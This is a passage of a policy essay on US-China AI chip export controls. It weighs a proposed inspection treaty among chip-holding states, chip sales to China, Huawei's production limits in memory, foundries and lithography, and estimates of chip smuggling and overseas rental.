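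Inspections could also help spies. The draft would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site, and staff would examine code only under supervision. Inspections of military and intelligence data centres could rely more on instruments and less on foreign visitors, but somebody would still have to check that those sites were not training banned models. India refused inspections of this kind for decades, though the draft would at least impose them on the United States too.

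These protections are weaker for other countries. A company in Paris that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to submit its code and data to a body that cannot withhold information from Washington or Beijing. The ban on larger runs limits the damage somewhat, because the most valuable secrets concern how to train frontier models, and that training would have stopped. In a milder club that let frontier training continue, companies would risk exposing much more valuable secrets.

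### A founder that breaks out

A member could accept the rules, collect chips and then suddenly start a banned project. If 16 H100s need two years to reach the banned level, a data centre with 100,000 of them needs less than three hours. It could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. A state that already had its chips would give far less warning than Japan did in 1934, when it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Japan's rivals had years to respond because warships take years to build.

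Scher and colleagues reply that governments can watch chips more easily, and disable them if necessary, when the chips are in a few declared places. Inspectors could also restrict the links between chips, which would let owners run existing models but make large-scale training very difficult. If members destroyed their chips and closed the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to break out, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and accept less warning of a breakout.

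The hardest problem is who would punish a founder that broke the treaty. The Council could order a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, so the accused founder could block any of these measures, just as Russia could have blocked its own suspension from the Kimberley Process. In practice the other founder would have to act alone. It could restart its own training, stop selling chips or sabotage the violator's data centres. The threat of these responses may deter cheating, but that deterrence would come from the two nuclear powers themselves, and the treaty would mainly give them better information about when to act.

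China would also object to the draft's plan to control or prohibit research on making AI chips and designing better ones. That would leave American designers and TSMC at the front of the industry and Chinese firms some years behind, and the United States could veto Chinese purchases of foreign chip-making machines. In return, China would get American chips and the United States would give up its lead in AI, but Beijing would probably ask to catch up in chip-making first, which the limits on machines are meant to prevent.

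Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government yet fears superintelligence enough to sign. The draft's careful inspection rules don't matter much unless both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Their trade negotiators held a first discussion of AI in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

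Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

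The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in an interview afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American labs needed to keep their lead over China.

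None of the announced agreements limits AI training, requires a count of chips or provides for inspections. Chips came up mainly as a trade dispute, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists that dispute among the issues the leaders left unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

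Still, Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures, which could include an incident channel, and work up to the full treaty. But Kratsios's statement rules out most of the later steps, at least under this administration. American policy is probably now a bigger obstacle to a jointly founded club than Chinese policy, though Beijing has not had to respond to a real proposal for inspections.

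### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The other case for including China needs no treaty. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that each Nvidia chip sold in China takes revenue from a Chinese rival such as Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's next design. Sales also keep Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's chips use a different platform, and a company that had moved its work there might not want to pay to switch back.

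Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has an obvious commercial interest, has made similar arguments. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, also warned in 2025 that China would develop its own chips if cut off from American ones, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). He particularly feared that Chinese chipmakers would use a monopoly at home to overtake their American rivals.

Critics reply that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, adds that even the weaker H20 is essential for training and running advanced AI models, and that China cannot make such chips in quantity. On that view, selling them gives China computing power it could not otherwise get.

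The fund shows what the Chinese government wanted, but Chinese companies mostly kept buying Nvidia's chips until the controls stopped them. The controls probably gave Huawei customers that a government fund alone could not. But American sellers cannot keep China dependent on their chips if Beijing blocks imports. ITIF notes that in September 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, China told its companies not to buy from Nvidia. In November 2026 Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, though Beijing's import limits explain at least part of that.

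ITIF's argument is also inconsistent. It says sales are safe because China has surplus computing capacity and does not need the H200, but also that they are useful because they would "keep China on the hook". If China does not need the chips, the United States gains little hold over it by selling them. This objection is weaker against the point about software, because a company can depend on familiar tools even when it has enough chips. But Chinese officials can also read that American supporters of the trade want it to make China dependent, which gives those officials a reason to limit the trade.

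### When sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers

Imports take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want a million AI chips a year, American companies offer them 500,000, and buyers prefer American chips to Chinese chips of equal power. The table shows what happens as Chinese production capacity grows.

| Chips Chinese factories could make | Chinese chips sold without imports | Chinese chips sold with imports | Sales Chinese makers lose | Chips China gains overall |
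|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

While Chinese factories can sell every chip they make, Krishnamoorthi is right, because imports add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. ITIF is right once the factories can meet demand, because imports then mostly replace Chinese chips. But by then Beijing would have more reason to block the imports, since it could do so without leaving its AI companies short of chips. American sales are therefore likely to hurt Huawei most at the point when China can easily refuse them.

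The example leaves out prices and software. Imports could lower what Huawei can charge even when it sells every chip it makes, and they could keep programmers on CUDA. Both effects support ITIF's case.

Senator Todd Young, a Republican, told Semafor that both sides' arguments "make great sense", and called for published limits that officials would revise as technology changed. Such limits would be easier to fit into a chip club than chip-by-chip decisions, provided they came with safety conditions.

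### A threat that loses force with use

Both arguments for keeping China inside are based on the idea that a threat to cut off chips works only while the target depends on them, and that carrying it out pushes the target to end that dependence. By contrast, a government that pays a fine can face another just as large the next year.

In the earlier example, the trade that China cannot replace is worth $20 billion a year. If China replaced another $3 billion of it each year after a cut-off, the trade still out of reach after four years would be worth $8 billion a year. If joining the club also cost China $8 billion a year, including the cost of depending on foreign chips, then a China that had not already joined would have no economic reason to do so.

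The threat of cutting off chips weakens over time even if it is never carried out, because a government that expects a cut-off will prepare for it. Better algorithms may weaken it further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI developers short of chips adapt by making their models more efficient, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and concludes that chip controls alone will not stop China's progress. It also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, so the chips evidently still have considerable value to them.

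Scher and colleagues would avoid wasting the threat of a cutoff by aiming it at states that cannot build a chip industry. ITIF would avoid wasting it by continuing to sell to China. But China's dependence would give the United States influence over Chinese AI safety only if the United States were willing to cut China off at some point and China believed that it would.

### Tracking chips or selling them

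The two approaches are compatible on chipmaking machines. The draft treaty would restrict these machines while letting members buy chips fairly freely, and a seller who wants China to remain dependent also has good reason to withhold the machines.

The two approaches conflict over what happens to a chip after it is sold. Under the treaty, inspectors would need to know where nearly every powerful chip was and what it was doing. A seller competing with Huawei would rather not attach such conditions, especially after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in the H20. The treaty would also end the largest training runs and might cap chip production, whereas Nvidia and its supporters want higher sales to pay for better chips.

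Scher and colleagues argue that members would have to find the chips already in use, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however many monitored ones the factories later add. Their limit for an undeclared cluster covers memory as well as speed. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the equivalent of 16 H100s. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so two ordinary eight-chip H200 servers in the same building would exceed it. The roughly 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November would fill 75,000 such servers. If they entered the mainland without a registry, the inspectors of any later treaty would have to find them.

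## How far China can supply its own AI chips

China makes AI chips in large numbers, but they provide only a small fraction of the computing power that American companies sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of China's domestically made AI compute, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations per second on paper, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

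Huawei cannot make up for a shortage of one component with a surplus of another. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, combines two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with eight stacks of HBM. With D working dies and M working stacks, Huawei can finish at most

min(D/2, M/8)

chips. If it had 6 million dies and 2 million stacks, it could make 250,000 chips, and 5.5 million dies would be left over.

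### Memory

Memory is currently the scarcer component. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks by 2025. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the United States announced controls on HBM but before it enforced them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

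China has barely begun to make its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller firm, XMC, supply HBM for only about a sixth of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips | Could China keep supplying it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | Probably |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | No |
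| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Yes, in growing amounts |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Only while smuggling continues |

The smuggling estimates are speculative. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products.

Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory instead of HBM, which makes them less useful. Slow memory does little harm while an AI model processes a user's prompt, because the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches. But it slows the chip down when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory over and over.

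Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. It assumed that CXMT would start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, and that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's output at first and 65% later. Huawei would then produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate excludes smuggled memory and chips without HBM, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total production. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

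The reason for the gap changes between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese firms can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028 its memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Huawei therefore gains less from additional Chinese memory unless its processors also improve.

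### Foundries and yield

SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many processor dies China can make is higher than most. Patel and colleagues put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to match SMIC's dies, but expected about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

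This is consistent with Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output, since the spare dies are useless without HBM. But it shows how much the memory controls matter. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's computing power on paper, so 5 million of them would provide roughly a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. A chip club that allowed HBM sales to China would lose most of its control over Chinese production, at least until the dies became scarce.

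Patel and colleagues underestimated how far Huawei could get with slower memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading models. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 chips using Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

SMIC also throws away many of the dies it makes. In 2025 its reported yield, the share of dies that work, was below 50%, against 90% at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Large dies are particularly wasteful. If a wafer has k defects per square millimetre at random places, the chance that a die of area A escapes them all is

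yield = e^(−kA).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of those in the 910C (about 665 square millimetres) would work, as would 35% of dies the size of those in this year's Ascend 950 (about 400 square millimetres). Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason, accepting a less powerful chip so that it could make many more.

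Production is also slow. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, while TSMC takes about three months for similar products, according to JP Morgan estimates reported in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware).

### Lithography

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its best chips with immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. To draw finer circuits than one exposure allows, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. Nearly all of these machines come from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so it can keep making chips for years if it can keep them running, but it cannot expand production freely.

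*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use. It forecasts immersion DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s and EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips in the late 2030s. The estimates are guided by ASML's history. For example, one method for EUV adds 12 to 14 years to the date of China's 2025 prototype, which gives 2037 to 2039.

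The three forecasters acknowledge that one company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which of ASML's approaches failed, has hired former ASML engineers, and has far more state money behind it. But its suppliers have less experience, which could slow it down. For example, Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic machines whenever they could get ASML's, so Chinese toolmakers have had less chance to fix faults that only show up in a working factory.

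A month later, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was already making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that many critical parts still come from Japan and that the first machines are for testing on production lines. The Financial Times had compared an earlier version with a model ASML introduced in 2008.

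The news contradicts the June forecast less than it seems to, because Low and colleagues were predicting large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips, not the first deliveries. They also knew that a Chinese toolmaker was aiming for mass production as early as 2027. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, but TSMC did not begin making 7-nanometre chips until 2018.

Still, China has less to learn than TSMC had, since SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's machines. More importantly, SMIC, CXMT and another large chipmaker were due to receive the first Chinese machines, and Low and colleagues said the best sign of progress would be Chinese chipmakers using Chinese machines. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of immersion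 machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), though they do not specify 7-nanometre chips. It seems reasonable to bring the immersion forecast forward by a few years, to the early 2030s. If the 20 machines for 2027 arrive and make chips at a good yield, the forecast should be earlier still.

A Chinese prototype shown in October 2026 gives little reason to change the EUV forecast. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, built an EUV light source with 90% Chinese parts, and its staff said mass production was three to five years away. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines have about 600. If exposure time depends only on the power of the light, a machine with the Chinese source would take 40 times as long to expose each wafer.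 It would also need mirrors and many other parts that China has never made commercially. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suggested that the announcement was partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless.

Chinese engineers finished a full EUV prototype in early 2025, but it had not made a chip by this summer. Beijing wants it to make chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's experience suggests that it would then take several more years before such a machine could make chips profitably in large numbers.

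### Performance and software

Without EUV, Huawei gets fewer transistors onto each chip. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million on a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

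The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for running models. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. China may therefore find it easier to serve users with its own chips than to train frontier models on them.

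Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 chips, and another, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But the 384-chip system uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, and data in the 8,192-chip system may have to cross several congested links. Huawei plans to start stacking one processor layer on top of another in 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Nvidia expects to do the same in 2028, with a denser manufacturing process.

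Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers can use. On paper, Huawei's 910C has 76% of an H100's computing power, but DeepSeek found that it delivered about 60% in practice. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Software is probably where China can improve fastest, because it needs no foreign machines. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. As more developers use Huawei's CANN software, they will find faults that Huawei can fix. Better software would get more out of China's chips without increasing their number.

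### Why Huawei can lead in China and trail in the world

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result with a simpler method. McGuire multiplied the chip performance in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans by the number of chips he assumed each would make. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which would provide under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 1% in 2027. If Huawei made twice as many chips in both years, those shares would be 4% and 2%. Even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

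McGuire uses these figures to argue for keeping the controls, but the conclusion about Huawei would hold even if the figures were quite far off. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a source. Epoch AI's model depends on SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production, and McGuire also drew on SemiAnalysis, so an error in SemiAnalysis's figures would affect all three.

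Sales data provide a partly independent check. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). To reach Epoch AI's 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half than in the first. If anything, Epoch AI may be overestimating Huawei's production.

The same data show how Huawei can be far behind Nvidia and still do well at home. Chinese suppliers' combined share of China's AI chip market has passed 50%, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). People sometimes credit Huawei alone with about half the market, but it had 28% in the first half of the year and Nvidia had 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Jensen Huang had said in May that Nvidia's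 share in China was zero, but IDC's count presumably includes weaker Nvidia products that he left out.

Both figures are shares of the number of chips sold in China, so they count a weak chip the same as a strong one and leave out the far larger sales elsewhere. Epoch AI's 4% compares the total computing power of Huawei's chips with that of all the chips Nvidia makes.

A ban on imports can also raise Huawei's share without giving China any more chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). If Nvidia had shipped as many as it did a year earlier and every other company had sold the number it actually sold, the market would have been about 2.5 million chips instead of 2 million, and Huawei's share would have been 23%.

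### What China would give up by staying outside

China's own production enters the joining condition, p(1 − s)V > c + d, through s, the share of the trade's value that China can get without the club. Estimating s requires comparing that production with the compute China would acquire if it could buy freely. Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's, but setting s at 4% would be right only if China wanted to buy Nvidia's entire output.

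Nobody knows how much compute China would acquire with free access. McGuire notes that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Suppose China's total compute purchases, including Chinese chips, would equal 20% of Nvidia's output, and let V be their value. In 2026 the compute would amount to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding other Chinese makers' output to Huawei's 880,000 gives about 1.1 million, so s is 1.1/4.6, or 24%. If China wanted only half as much compute, s would be 48%, even with the same Chinese chip production.

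In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. In a slower case, with ten times the capacity, Huawei could make about 8.3 million if output grows in proportion to memory. Nvidia's output is just as important because it affects how much China would want to buy. Epoch AI expects it to be nearly 100 million in 2028, so the table shows one case in which it stays at 100 million and one in which it doubles.

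The table also assumes that Huawei still accounts for 80% of Chinese output, that China would still want 20% of Nvidia's output, that V is $50 billion a year, and that p, the chance of access, is 90%. The last column is the highest total cost of compliance and dependence (c + d) at which China should join.

| Case | Nvidia's output (millions) | What China would want (millions) | What China could make (millions) | s | Highest acceptable cost |
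|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 24% | $34 billion |
| 2030, slower memory growth, Nvidia doubles | 200 | 40 | 10.4 | 26% | $33 billion |
| 2030, faster memory growth, Nvidia stays level | 100 | 20 | 18.8 | 94% | $3 billion |

In the slower case, Chinese factories make more than nine times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026, but China needs the club almost as much as before because its demand grows nearly as fast. In the faster case, China could supply 94% of the compute it wanted and would refuse all but the mildest conditions. That figure is close to the worst case for the club, because it assumes Nvidia makes no progress for two years, which is unlikely. With the same faster memory growth and a doubling by Nvidia, the share would be about 47%.

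China's position could also worsen before it improves. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028 and Nvidia makes 100 million, s falls to about 6%. Chips with slower memory, or chips that China smuggled in or rented abroad, would raise that figure. Still, a club would probably have more to offer China in 2028, after the foreign memory has run out, than it does now.

China may want less than the assumed 20% of Nvidia's output. Chinese cloud companies spend about a seventh as much on AI data centres as American ones, according to McGuire, who attributes the gap to the shortage of chips. If a lack of money or customers would also limit their spending, s is higher in every row.

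A government short of compute would supply its army and its best AI companies first, so China would give up its less valuable uses. Suppose the value of compute rises with its square root, so that four times the compute is worth only twice as much. Then 24% of the compute China wants would provide 49% of the value, and the highest cost it should accept in 2026 would fall from $34 billion to $23 billion. The weakness of Chinese chips in training would raise that limit, because a company that needs to train a frontier model cannot simply use more of them instead.

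### Whether the controls sped China up

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the export controls helped Chinese chipmakers. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Chinese developers would also have had much less reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

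The controls seem to have helped Chinese toolmakers as well. Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools. But in lithography the Chinese share is only 18%, and most of that is for older chips and for packaging.

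But Beijing was already trying to build up its chip industry before the export controls, and no comparable country avoided them, so the effect of the controls can't be clearly separated from the effect of Chinese policy.

US export controls also affect Huawei in opposite ways. Stopping Nvidia from selling to China gives Huawei customers, but stopping Samsung from selling HBM and ASML from selling EUV machines keeps Huawei from making enough chips for them. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 5 million chips with plentiful memory, against 300,000 without it, suggests that the limits on supply have had much the larger effect so far. But that estimate assumes enough Chinese demand. If Nvidia had also been free to sell in China, Huawei might not have found buyers for 5 million chips.

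The controls have therefore probably reduced the number of chips China makes in the 2020s while bringing forward the date when it can make them without foreign help. They have also directed Chinese investment towards whatever they don't cover. Huawei's plan to stack processors depends on machines called hybrid bonders, most of which China can still import. Besi is the leading Dutch supplier of one type, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. A club that restricted these machines too could delay Huawei's plan. But it would also give Naura, a Chinese toolmaker that introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, the customers it needs to improve the machine.

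## Whether the members would keep the club closed

China can manage without the club in ways other than making its own chips. Chinese companies can smuggle in the members' chips or rent them abroad, and a member government may prefer selling to China over staying in the club.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI compute, and three-quarters of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have come from smugglers.

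Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But some smuggling presumably goes unnoticed, and Epoch AI could not tell whether investigators had found a tenth of the trade or four-fifths.

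Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so they are not really separate evidence. Trade records do provide separate evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

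Smuggling raises s, the share of the trade's value that China can get without the club. In the earlier estimate for 2026, s was 24%. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers brought in the same amount in 2026, s would rise to 34%, and the highest cost at which China should join would fall from $34 billion to about $30 billion. If they brought in the amount at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, s would be 52% and the highest cost would be about $22 billion. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

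So smuggling on the recent scale would weaken the club without making it pointless. But smuggling might grow. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter US rules made it more profitable. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so the authorities there have no reason to help stop it.

American investigators usually discover chip smuggling late. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip tracking, reports that in this and similar cases investigators did not work out where the chips had gone until months or years afterwards. By then a buyer could have trained several models on them.

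On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had conceded that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling.

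Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's testimony reveals little about the scale of smuggling, but it does make it hard for a club's designers to rely on the seller's own checks, because Nvidia has the best records in the trade and still could not say what had happened to its customer's chips.

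### Rented chips

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If the 86,000 processors that Nvidia counted were as powerful on average as the missing ones, they would provide about 190,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a sixth of what China is likely to make for itself in 2026. Megaspeed alone owned this capacity, though it may have had other customers.

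The United States restricted this trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

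That threshold would keep Chinese companies from renting a frontier-sized cluster without permission, but not from training older kinds of models. In about six and a half weeks, 760 H100s running at half their top speed could perform as many calculations as DeepSeek-V3's training required. A club concerned about particular dangerous capabilities would therefore need a lower limit, or inspectors who could check what customers were running.

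The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's official text, warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under American export rules. Trager and colleagues would punish lax members of their club in much the same way, but with the members' prior agreement. Under the rule, the United States alone decides which countries have been lax.

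These countries have money at stake. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia's government said in November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. Such a law could become Malaysia's part of a certification system, though it could also be a way to keep American officials from doing the supervising.

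Even within the American government, officials disagreed about closing this route. The Commerce Department normally writes chip rules, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department's announcement attributed this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this to mean that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Earlier in the year, the same administration had approved direct sales of H200s to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both call for keeping advanced chips from China. A club would need the White House and Commerce to support that policy for years.

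### The Chip Security Act

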